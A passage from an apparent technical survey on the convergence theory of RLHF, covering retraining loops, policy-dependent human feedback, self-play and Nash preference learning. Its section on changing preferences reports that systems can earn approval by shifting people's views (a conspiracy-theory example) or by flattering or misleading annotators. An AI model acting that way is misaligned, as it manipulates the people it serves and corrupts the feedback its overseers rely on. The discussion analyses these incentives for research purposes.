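Two details of such methods weaken the smoothing a KL penalty provides. Cooper samples several responses to each question and rescales their scores to a standard spread, so if there are only two, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 have the same effect as scores of 0 and 1. Both methods also measure the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total. With beta at 0.1, if a response starts as likely as its rival and always scores 0.01 higher, its share of their combined probability is 52.5% after one fully optimised round and 99.3% after fifty.

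## When judgements depend on the policy being judged

When judges' standards drift for reasons unrelated to the learner, developers can wait for the standards to settle or retrain often enough to keep up. Neither approach is sure to work if the standards change because the policy changed. People may reach a steady view of the current policy if developers wait, but the next round of training replaces that policy and their view shifts again. Training faster makes the standards change faster too.

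Even if judges never change their minds, the fitted scores depend on which responses people compare, and therefore on the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that training against a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses may miss the best policy, even with unlimited data. Collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's responses corrects the fit but makes the data depend on the policy.

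When feedback depends on the policy, changing the policy also changes how people judge the same behaviour. They may tire of a phrase that a chatbot overuses, or they may judge an action by what they expect the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a labeller who prefers a route that would be best for a flawless agent, although a less capable agent would fail on it. The labeller's preference could reverse if they learned how well the agent actually performs.

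### Stable policies and best policies

Retraining is a loop. Developers deploy a policy π, people judge its behaviour, the judgements yield a reward function r_π, and the developers train a new policy to maximise r_π. Then they deploy the new policy and start again. Let V(π, r) be the value of policy π under reward function r. A stable policy is the best response to its own feedback:

V(π, r_π) ≥ V(π′, r_π) for every other policy π′

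Another round of training therefore leaves it unchanged. The best policy earns the most when people judge each policy by the standards it gives rise to:

V(π, r_π) ≥ V(π′, r_π′) for every other policy π′

The two definitions differ only in the last subscript. They come from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which is about predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended the idea to policies that change their own rewards and transition probabilities.

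Mandal and colleagues show with a one-state example that a stable policy need not be the best one. In the example, a policy chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a earns 0.5 − 0.2θ, and b earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. A policy that always chooses b earns 0.5 per step. It is stable because both actions earn 0.5 when θ is 0, so no other policy could do better with those rewards. But a policy that chooses a a quarter of the time earns 0.45 from a and 0.55 from b, which averages 0.525. The average is higher because choosing a some of the time raises the reward for b.

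Retraining loses this gain. When θ is a quarter, b has the higher reward, so the next policy always chooses b and earns 0.5 again. The second claim about convergence still holds in each round, because training settles on the best policy for the reward function in use. But when the policy helps to determine that reward, the claim does not prevent the loop from ending at an inferior policy.

### When retraining converges

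Each round of retraining turns one set of model parameters into another, so the loop converges if this operation is a contraction. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it is a contraction under three conditions. The first is that the data distribution moves by at most s × x when the deployed parameters move by a distance x. The second is smoothness, meaning that the gradient of the loss changes by at most L times any change in the data or the parameters. The third is strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction.

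The proof follows the minimum of the loss from one round to the next. If the deployed parameters move by x, the data move by at most s × x, so the gradient at the old minimum changes by at most L × s × x. Because the loss curves by at least m, the new minimum lies within

(s × L / m) × x

of the old one. If s × L / m is below 1, the operation is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point, which is the only stable set of parameters.

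All three conditions are necessary. Suppose we choose a number θ between −1 and 1 to minimise the loss y × θ, and deploying θ sets y to sθ, where s is positive. This loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. If the deployed θ is slightly positive, the loss is lowest at −1, and once −1 is deployed, it is lowest at 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small s is, although 0 is a stable point. An abrupt reaction can mean that no stable point exists. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise, no prediction matches the outcome it produces.

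Reinforcement learning usually lacks the required curvature, because the return is a linear function of the policy's discounted visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state. A linear function is highest at a corner of the region of possible counts. A tiny change in reward can make a different corner the highest, so the best policy can change abruptly.

Mandal and colleagues remove the jumps by subtracting a regularisation term from the return, λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit counts, which gives the objective a single, rounded peak. In the simplest case, the policy changes only the rewards, and maximising the regularised return means finding the possible visit counts closest to r/λ, where r is the list of rewards. When r moves by some distance, the closest point moves by at most that distance divided by λ. So if the rewards move at most ε times as far as the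 visit counts did, retraining converges whenever λ is greater than ε.

Their theorem also covers policies that change the transition probabilities, which shifts the region of possible visit counts itself. It requires

λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − gamma)⁴

where S is the number of states and ε_p measures how strongly the transitions react. With ten states, gamma at 0.9 and fixed transitions, λ has to exceed about 7.6 million times ε, whereas the direct argument above needs only ε. The general condition is thus far from necessary in the one-step set-up, where a chatbot's answer leads to no later state. Where transitions do react, a penalty that meets it would overwhelm the reward unless the reaction were minute.

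### Two answers and a tired audience

Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B, and judges tire of whichever is more common. If p is the share of A, then A's reward minus B's is 1 − 2p. At 60% A, the judges slightly prefer B. If the developers train the next policy to choose the better answer every time, it gives only B. The judges then strongly prefer A, so the following policy gives only A, and the policies keep alternating forever. An even split can persist because the two answers tie, but any departure from it starts the alternation.

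Now add a KL penalty of strength beta, with a reference policy that gives both answers equally often. By the exact solution of the penalised problem, the next share of A is

σ( (1 − 2p) / beta )

where σ is the logistic function. An even split is still a fixed point. Near it, the slope of this function is −1/(2 × beta), so each round multiplies a small deviation by that factor and reverses its direction. With beta at 1, the factor is −0.5 and the deviations die out. With beta at 0.25, it is −2 and they grow until the curve flattens.

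| Round | Share of A, no penalty | Share of A, beta = 1 | Share of A, beta = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 45% | 31% |
| 2 | 100% | 52% | 82% |
| 3 | 0% | 49% | 7% |
| 4 | 100% | 51% | 97% |

In the last column, the share eventually alternates between about 2% and 98%. Within each round the reward model is frozen, and training converges to the exact optimum. The oscillation comes entirely from the outer loop, so a developer who checks only that each training run has converged would miss it.

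The slope is steepest at an even split, so any beta above 0.5 makes the whole operation a contraction. However, a strong penalty also holds the policy close to the reference. That does no harm here because the reference happens to be the stable policy, but in practice this would be a coincidence. Developers can also move the policy only part of the way in each round. With beta at 0.25, going halfway from the old share to the new one changes the factor from −2 to −0.5, and the loop converges.

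Comparisons between answers cannot show whether the even split is the best policy. If A earns 1 − p and B earns p, where p is A's share of the answers, the average reward is highest at an even split. If A earns 1 − 2p and B always earns 0, the gap between A and B is the same as before at every p, but the average reward is highest when A makes up a quarter of the answers. Judges who only compare the two answers would give identical verdicts in both cases. The unknown level of the scores is harmless when the reward is fixed, because it cancels when policies are compared, but a level that depends on the policy can change which policy is best.

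### Retraining in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, apply Perdomo and colleagues' theorem to repeated rounds of RLHF. They treat the reward model as the deployed model. Its parameters determine the policy, the policy determines which responses people compare, and those comparisons determine the next reward model. A reward model is stable if refitting it on the responses of the policy trained against it gives the same model. But the theorem requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the responses. Wolf and colleagues argue that proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm for the last step of RLHF, generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward can have a very different best policy. When the condition is violated, the theorem no longer guarantees fast convergence.

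The argument shows only that a sufficient condition for convergence fails, so the loop may still converge. It also does not hold in general for exact training with a KL penalty, which removes the jumps. But Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty in their experiments. With their beta of 0.0001, the factor in the two-answer example would be −5,000. The theorem's third condition, strong convexity, is not met either. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so the loss is not strongly convex even in a table of scores, let alone in the weights of a neural network.

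According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), once s × L / m is slightly above the threshold of 1, finding a stable point becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Computer scientists know no efficient algorithm for that and doubt that one exists. This is a worst-case result, however, and in the two-answer example a stable policy is obvious even though retraining fails to reach it.

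One way around the difficulty is to accept a random mixture of policies. An algorithm has no regret if, over many rounds, its average result becomes at least as good as that of the best single choice in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that drawing with equal probability from the models such an algorithm produces gives a stable mixture, meaning that no single alternative would have done better on the data the mixture generated. This holds however abruptly people react.

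Alternating between A and B does not qualify, even though it gives A half the time. If A earns 1 − p and B earns p, the alternating policy always gives the answer people are tired of and earns 0, while always giving A would have earned an average of 0.5 on the same feedback. The algorithm has to shift its probabilities gradually. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model under conditions like those of the original theorem, so the mixture matters most where those conditions fail.

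Tasks with many steps are harder. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a task in which the policy changes the transitions and, for every mixture of policies, some other policy does better by at least a fixed amount. If the policy affects only the rewards, as in the one-step chatbot, a gradual algorithm reaches a stable mixture with no limit on how the rewards react. This guarantee applies to the mixture of policies from all rounds, not to the latest policy, which is usually the one developers release.

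### Feedback that follows the gradient

Policy-dependent feedback can also be what the learner needs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* models a trainer's rating as the action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions in a one-step task are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle action gets a rating of about +0.5 while the learner almost always chooses the worst action, and about −0.5 once it almost always chooses the best. The best action's rating approaches 0 as the learner chooses it more often, so the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback.

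These ratings would mislead a method that treats them as a fixed reward. If a reward model learned +0.5 for the middle action early in training and 0 for the best action later on, it would rank them the wrong way round and the learner would unlearn its progress. The paper's algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), avoids this by applying each rating f directly to the policy:

new θ = old θ + α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

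Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and α for the step size. By the policy gradient theorem, the gradient of the expected return J is proportional to the average, over the states the policy visits, of

Σ over a of ∇π(a | s) × Q^π(s, a)

The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting the policy's average value V^π(s) from every Q^π(s, a) therefore replaces Q^π with the advantage without changing the policy gradient sum. The learner takes action a with probability π(a | s), so dividing each update by that probability makes the average update equal to this sum.

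If the average rating equals the advantage, each update follows the gradient of J. The ratings keep changing, but J depends only on the trainer's fixed underlying reward. Gains from successive updates therefore add up as they do in the classical proof, and with suitable step sizes the policy approaches a local optimum or another point where the gradient is zero.

The result depends on how closely people's ratings resemble advantages. The paper acknowledges that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy exactly, and must instead estimate it from behaviour. Random errors in that estimate average out, but if a trainer exaggerates progress in some states and ignores it in others, the direction of the update changes and the proof no longer applies.

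For chatbots trained in one step on comparisons, this kind of policy dependence cancels out. As the policy improves, the advantage of every response to a given prompt falls by the same amount, so the gaps between responses don't change. The tired judges' dependence does not cancel out, because their preference between A and B reverses. To find out which kind is present, a developer could ask people to compare the same two responses before and after the policy changes.

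*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH wrongly gives an update at the tenth step of an episode as much weight as one at the first, although the discounted objective gives later steps less weight. In the paper's example, going left earns a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if gamma is above 0.6. With gamma at 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH still learns to go left if the trainer's ratings are the immediate rewards.

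Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by gamma^t. It also applies each rating to all the actions taken so far in the episode, through a running sum called an eligibility trace. Shah and colleagues analyse it for three types of feedback:

- Reward feedback rates the immediate result of an action. Each action then receives credit for the discounted sum of all later ratings, which on average is its Q-value, so the update follows the policy gradient.
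- Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 if it does not. Treated as a reward, it reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − gamma) only if every action matches, so the best policy for this reward is the target itself.
- Advantage feedback gives each action credit for its own advantage and for those of later actions. A policy's advantages average zero over its own choices, so the later terms vanish on average and the policy gradient remains.

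For reward and advantage feedback, the theorems show that the learner converges to a local optimum or a saddle point. For policy feedback, the claim that the learner ends up near the target policy assumes that it gets near the best policy for the substitute reward, which the gradient argument does not prove. The derivations also treat the policy as fixed during an episode, but the algorithm updates it after every step, so they are accurate only for small step sizes.

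Q-learning is proven to converge with the first two types of feedback, because both give a fixed reward for each state and action. With advantage feedback, the values and the ratings would have to converge together. Shah and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated 10-by-10 grid but did not prove that it happens in general. They conjecture that a carefully chosen schedule of step sizes would help.

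### When the system changes what people want

A method that aims for the best policy instead of a stable one has to learn how feedback responds to the policy. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it produces, while checking whether it is the best requires knowing what data every alternative would have produced. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that estimates the response by trying slightly different policies and comparing their results. It reaches the best policy in a reasonable number of steps if people's reactions change smoothly with the policy and the regularisation outweighs those reactions.

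Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the best policy the more desirable target because it achieves the lowest loss. That is reasonable for a navigation system whose forecasts cause traffic jams. It is more troubling when the policy affects the people judging it, because a policy can earn better judgements by making people easier to please. Retraining can have this effect only by accident, whereas an algorithm that finds the best policy will use it whenever it lowers the loss.

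Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a person whose tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If the person likes an item at least slightly at the start, a recommender that always shows that item eventually gets nearly perfect ratings. With an initial rating of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a step size of 0.1, the rating rises to 0.74 after 25 showings and above 0.99 after 50. The recommender's policy never changes, its ratings approach the maximum, and the person sincerely likes what it shows. All three claims about convergence appear to hold because the repeated showings have changed the person's tastes to match the policy.

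*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes such situations with dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. These add the person's cognitive state to the usual model. This state includes anything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state.

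In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. The first such step is worth −100 by his original standards, and each further step is worth +100 by his new ones. If the objective scores each step by Bob's standards at the time, converting him raises the total score when the system plans three or more steps ahead. If it scores every step by his final standards, converting him raises the total score even with a single step. Scoring by his initial standards protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, the system works to keep him one.

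Using a person's initial standards to judge outcomes can also reward a system for changing that person. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the reward is −10 per step by his later standards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find fault with each.

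| Objective | Standards that score each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can entrench old views or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their standards, and can still reward influence |
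| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, with influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, one step ahead | Can still reward influence that works at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

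The paper compares standard RLHF for language models to the final-reward objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response that flatters or misleads the annotator into approval therefore counts as a success. Planning over a shorter horizon removes some incentives for influence and creates others. For instance, a system that looks only one step ahead benefits from clickbait, while one that looks further ahead does not, because it foresees the loss of trust.

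### Whose preferences count

Hidden context is harmless when developers can add it to the state, and adding the person's cognitive state partly solves the problem here too. Developers can then pick any objective in the table that maximises a sum of rewards and get an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward, although for some objectives the state must also include the history. The classical theorems then apply, and training can converge to the optimum. But each objective has a different optimum, and the mathematics does not determine which one to use. Bob's numbers could equally describe a pupil who hates the first violin lesson and loves all the later ones, and many people would then approve of the influence. So "converges to the optimum" has no definite meaning until somebody decides which version of the person sets the standard.

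Dean and Morgenstern propose keeping a person's preferences unchanged. Their algorithm chooses a varied mix of items whose effects on the person's tastes roughly cancel, provided the catalogue is rich enough. This prevents manipulation, but it also rules out most of what a teacher or therapist does, and it treats the person's starting preferences as legitimate even if an earlier system produced them.

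Respect for autonomy suggests giving priority to what a person wants now. Carroll and colleagues test that intuition with Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order a burger and fries. Obeying the later request defeats the purpose of the earlier one. Another position is to follow idealised preferences, those the person would hold if they were better informed or free of certain biases. That would justify overruling either of Alice's requests, but designers would have to work out what the ideal Alice wants, and if they got it wrong, she would see the result as plain paternalism.

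Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, considers every version the person could become instead of choosing one. It permits a policy only if all of them would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that no other permitted policy improves on for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, the only permitted policy is inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a result is a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

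The proposal still contains a value judgement, because it gives a veto to every reachable version of a person, including versions that only manipulation could produce. It also needs a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a chatbot that has to reply. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive notion of optimality exists for changing preferences. They are more hopeful about acceptable behaviour, because people often help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which version's wishes count.

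## Replacing the reward with a game between policies

Judges whose tastes never change can still produce a preference cycle, which no reward function can represent. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, the Bradley-Terry fit either ties the three answers or ranks them by which pairs people happened to compare. The main theoretical response is to stop using a reward function. Developers instead train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. They then look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy.

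Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that a preference model can represent cycles. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, its target also doesn't depend on how developers sampled the responses, because each pair has its own true probability, so developers can keep the model between training rounds and add new comparisons. In practice, if nobody has compared C with A, the model has to predict the result from similar pairs and may be wrong.

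### A policy that nothing beats

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The minimax winner is the policy with the highest win rate against its own strongest opponent. No policy can guarantee a win rate above ½, since any policy ties with a copy of itself, but some policy does guarantee ½.

Suppose there are finitely many responses and policies may choose among them at random. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then says that the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter:

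v = max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) = min over π′ of max over π of P(π ≻ π′)

Since P(π ≻ π′) = 1 − P(π′ ≻ π), the right-hand side equals 1 − max over π′ of min over π of P(π′ ≻ π). Swapping the names π and π′ shows that the subtracted term is v, so v = 1 − v and v = ½.

The result is a Nash equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game, meaning that if both players use this policy, neither gains by switching. In the two-thirds cycle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. Always answering A has an average win rate of exactly ½ against it, because A ties with itself and beats B by the same margin as it loses to C. The same holds for B and C.

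If one response beats every other head to head, always giving that response is the minimax winner. In the earlier example of five judges, that response is A, which wins every vote by three to two, even though B has the highest Borda count. If a single reward function explains all the preferences, the winner is the response with the highest reward, so in that case the new goal agrees with maximizing reward. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that if two groups of judges share a minimax winner, it remains a minimax winner when the groups are merged, because a policy that wins at least half the time in each group also does so in the merged one.

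Despite these advantages, the policy is unbeaten only on average over its own random choices. In the cycle, whichever answer it gives, two-thirds of people would have preferred some other answer. The minimax winner also doesn't reflect how much people care. The college advice chatbot would still never mention the grant, because most users mildly prefer answers without it.

### Self-play goes round in circles

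A learner can find the winner by playing against itself. It treats P(y ≻ π), the chance that response y beats its current policy π, as the reward for y. This reward depends on the policy, as in repeated retraining, and every policy earns ½ under its own reward. A policy is therefore stable if and only if no other policy beats it more than half the time, which makes the stable policies the minimax winners.

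Retraining fully at each step doesn't find them. If the policy always gives A, the best reply is C, then B, then A again. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, who apply the approach to image generators, reject this greedy update as unstable and keep each new policy close to the previous one. The standard cautious version is the multiplicative update:

new share of y ∝ old share of y × exp( η × P(y ≻ π) )

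where η is the step size and ∝ means that the learner rescales the shares to add up to 1. Take the two-thirds cycle and start with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C. Their win rates against this policy are 0.517, 0.45 and 0.533. With a step size of 2, the first update moves the shares to 0.516, 0.271 and 0.213. A still gains a little, because B is still common enough for A to profit from it, but C gains faster. The table follows the policy for one full circuit.

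| Updates | Current policy (A, B, C) | Average of all policies so far (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 9 | 39%, 16%, 45% | 48%, 21%, 31% |
| 18 | 15%, 35%, 50% | 36%, 22%, 42% |
| 27 | 23%, 60%, 17% | 30%, 32%, 38% |
| 36 | 62%, 25%, 13% | 33%, 35%, 32% |

The policy favours A, then C, then B, then A again, with the favoured answer's share peaking higher each time, at 53%, 56%, 61% and 65%. After 36 updates, C wins 56% of the time against the current policy, up from 53% at the start, but no answer wins more than 50.5% of the time against the average policy.

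A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but cannot stop it. Each update is equivalent to multiplying each share by exp(η × margin), where the margin is the win rate minus ½, because rescaling cancels the effect of subtracting ½. The three margins add up to zero, so the multiplication leaves the product of the three shares unchanged. But the shares now add up to more than 1, because the margins average zero under the policy and the exponential function curves upwards. Rescaling the shares to add up to 1 shrinks each of them, which lowers their product. The product is highest when the shares are equal, so every update takes the policy further from the even split by this measure.

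Other update rules in this family have the same problem. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) studies a broad class of them in continuous time. It shows that no region smaller than the whole space attracts the learner if improving moves lead from every combination of choices to every other, as they do in this cycle.

### Why the average converges

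The average policy is hard to beat because the learner's average regret goes to zero under multiplicative updates with suitably small or shrinking steps. A learner that plays itself has a win rate of ½ in every round, so its average regret is the best fixed policy's average win rate against it, minus ½. For any fixed policy π, the average of P(π ≻ π_t) over the rounds is therefore at most ½ plus the average regret. This average is also π's win rate against the average policy, because win rates are linear in the opponent's probabilities. So no policy's win rate against the average policy exceeds ½ by more than the average regret.

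Swamy and colleagues turn this argument into an algorithm, self-play preference optimisation. It samples several attempts from the current policy, has a person or a preference model compare them, and rewards each attempt with its share of wins. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, but they prove that one is enough because the game is symmetric. For a task with H steps and |A| actions per step, the average policy after T updates is within 8H × √(log |A| / T) of a minimax winner, on a scale where preferences run from −1 to 1. With one step and a million possible responses, a million updates reduce this bound to 0.03. If one policy clearly beats all the others, the error falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

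They also prove that reward-based training and direct preference optimisation can miss the minimax winner. If A's win rate over B rises to 70% while the other two win rates stay at two-thirds, the minimax winner gives A and B 31.25% of the time each and C 37.5%. Without a penalty, a reward function can only give the highest score to one answer, two tied answers or all three, so it cannot single out that mixture. Refitting the reward model very often on the latest policy's responses comes closer, because the model's scores then approximate the win rates that self-play uses.

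### Reaching the goal with the last policy

An average of policies is easy to compute when each policy is a short table. It is harder for language models, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average the probabilities they give to responses. Developers could keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each conversation, but at two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so a thousand versions would need 14 terabytes. In practice, Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data, but their theorem doesn't cover this choice. It would not help much in the run above, where even the best of the 37 policies loses to some answer 53% of the time.

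Theorists have therefore looked for algorithms whose last iterate converges. One remedy is a KL penalty. Munos and colleagues subtract beta times each policy's KL divergence from the reference policy from its payoff, and prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( P(y ≻ π) / beta )

This is the exact solution for a fixed reward, with the response's win rate against the policy itself in place of the reward.

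Their algorithm, Nash-MD, doesn't play against the current policy. Its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, with probabilities proportional to π^(1 − η × beta) × π_ref^(η × beta). The algorithm then applies a multiplicative update to the blend, using win rates against the blend. If D is the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy, each update gives

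new D ≤ (1 − η × beta) × old D + 2η²

The first term shrinks the distance to one fixed target, much as gamma does in value iteration. Decreasing step sizes remove the second term. With the schedule Munos and colleagues choose, D is at most 8 / (beta² × (T + 1)) after T updates. The theorem applies to policies stored as tables and assumes the preference probabilities are known.

The penalty counteracts the outward drift by pulling the policy back towards the reference. In plain self-play with a penalty, a step size of 2 and a uniform reference policy, each update near the even split brings the policy 18% closer to it when beta is 0.1 and 0.1% closer when beta is 0.01. When beta is 0.005, the penalty is too weak for this step size, and the policy still spirals outwards.

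The drawback is that the equilibrium changes unless the reference policy is already a minimax winner. For example, the reference policy might choose A and B a quarter of the time each and C half the time.

| KL penalty, beta | Equilibrium (A, B, C) | Best opponent's win rate | Updates for Munos and colleagues' bound to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23%, 35%, 42% | 53.2% | About 80,000 |
| 0.01 | 32%, 35%, 33% | 50.3% | About 8 million |
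| None | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50% | No guarantee |

A weaker penalty gives the algorithm a better target but a worse guarantee of reaching it. The update counts are upper bounds, so the algorithm may need far fewer updates.

### Last-iterate convergence without a penalty

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple way to avoid the shift. Each player runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm but plays the running average of the policies it recommends. The algorithm still needs the win rates against the opponent's latest recommended policy, but the opponent has played only the average. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, the player can recover them from the win rates against successive averages. In the cycle, A's win rate is 0.5167 against the starting policy and 0.5131 against the average of the first two. Doubling the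 second figure and subtracting the first gives 0.5096, A's win rate against the second policy alone.

The last policy played is thus the old average, so the old guarantee applies to it. For two-player games with d options, its distance from equilibrium after T rounds falls in proportion to log d / T if the players see the win rate of every option. If they see only the outcome of the option they tried, the distance shrinks more slowly, at about T^(−1/5), so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) studies an intermediate case, better suited to self-play, in which the learner also records what the opponent did.

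For a language model, though, this reduction only moves the difficulty from deployment to training. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the learner has to compute the running average, and a network has to represent that average during training. The reduction also relies on linear payoffs, so it doesn't apply without modification when the game includes a KL penalty.

Optimistic updates don't need averaging. The learner adds the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones, which amounts to guessing how its opponent will change. In the two-thirds cycle with a step size of 2, each ordinary update moves a policy near the even split about 1.8% further from it, while each optimistic update eventually moves the policy about 1.9% closer.

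Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that this works for every preference table with an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability (full support). After an initial period, the distance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per update. Earlier work had required the equilibrium to be unique. In simulated games with 10 or 100 options, optimistic updates did better than the alternatives, while methods with a KL penalty stopped improving at a distance that depended on beta. The team lacked the resources to test the method on a language model.

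The full-support condition is very restrictive for language, although Chen, Zhou and colleagues regard it as natural. If an equilibrium policy beats some response more than half the time, no equilibrium can use that response, so a single string of gibberish among the possible responses violates the condition. The five-judge example violates it too, since the only minimax winner always gives A. Developers could limit the game to a shortlist of good answers, but to satisfy the theorem they would need to know which answers belong on it. The bound on the initial period is also enormous, because it grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With a thousand responses, that factor alone is at least 10^18. Chen, Zhou and colleagues believe the bound is far from tight.

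| Method | What converges | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without regret (Swamy and colleagues) | Average policy | Minimax winner | Developers can deploy the average |
| Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues) | Last policy | Equilibrium of the penalised game | Known preference probabilities, policies stored as tables |
| Playing the running average (Cai and colleagues) | Last policy | Minimax winner | Linear payoffs and a computable average |
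| Optimistic updates (Chen, Zhou and colleagues) | Last policy | A minimax winner | An equilibrium that uses every response |

In practice, the learner must also estimate the preferences while it plays, and the theory for this case is less developed. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), an earlier algorithm with a good regret bound has to fit an explicit preference model and call a subroutine that solves minimax problems. Games with more than two policies are harder still, and *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that self-play has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium in them.

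### Gradients straight from comparisons

Another line of work also does without a reward model but keeps the classical goal. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate the policy gradient by trial and error. The algorithm nudges all the policy's parameters a small distance m in a random direction v, then runs the old and the nudged policy side by side. Several people compare each pair of runs. If 60% prefer the nudged policy's run, the Bradley-Terry model implies that its return is higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The algorithm averages these differences over many pairs and estimates the gradient as

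(d / m) × average difference × v

where d is the number of parameters. Directions that raise the return get a positive weight, and those that lower it get a negative one, so over many random directions the estimate points approximately uphill.

Unlike direct preference optimisation, the method works for tasks with many steps and random transitions. It converges to a policy where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy. The error bound contains the square of d, the number of parameters, so it is of little use for a network with billions of them.

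This approach does not train a reward model, but it still assumes that a reward exists. Zhang and Ying assume that every run has a true expected return and that the chance of preferring one run to another is a known function of the difference between their returns. In the two-thirds cycle, the algorithm would infer that the winner of each pair has a return log 2 higher than the loser's. No three fixed returns can produce all three differences, so the estimated direction of improvement keeps turning, and near the even split the policy cycles as it does in self-play.

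*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) relaxes one of the two assumptions. The function that turns differences in return into choice probabilities can be unknown, as long as it is smooth, symmetric and increasing. The algorithm takes a majority vote on whether the nudged policy is better, then moves the parameters along v or in the opposite direction. It still assumes that the votes depend on a true return.

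A majority can favour the policy with the lower average return, so judges have to compare batches of runs. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 5.5 in 80% of its runs and nothing in the rest, for an average of 4.4. Judges who always spot the higher return would prefer the second policy in 80% of single-run comparisons. If they compared the average returns of batches of 25 runs, they would prefer it only 10% of the time. Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately. With small batches, the algorithm can stall once the two policies are too similar for the votes to distinguish them.

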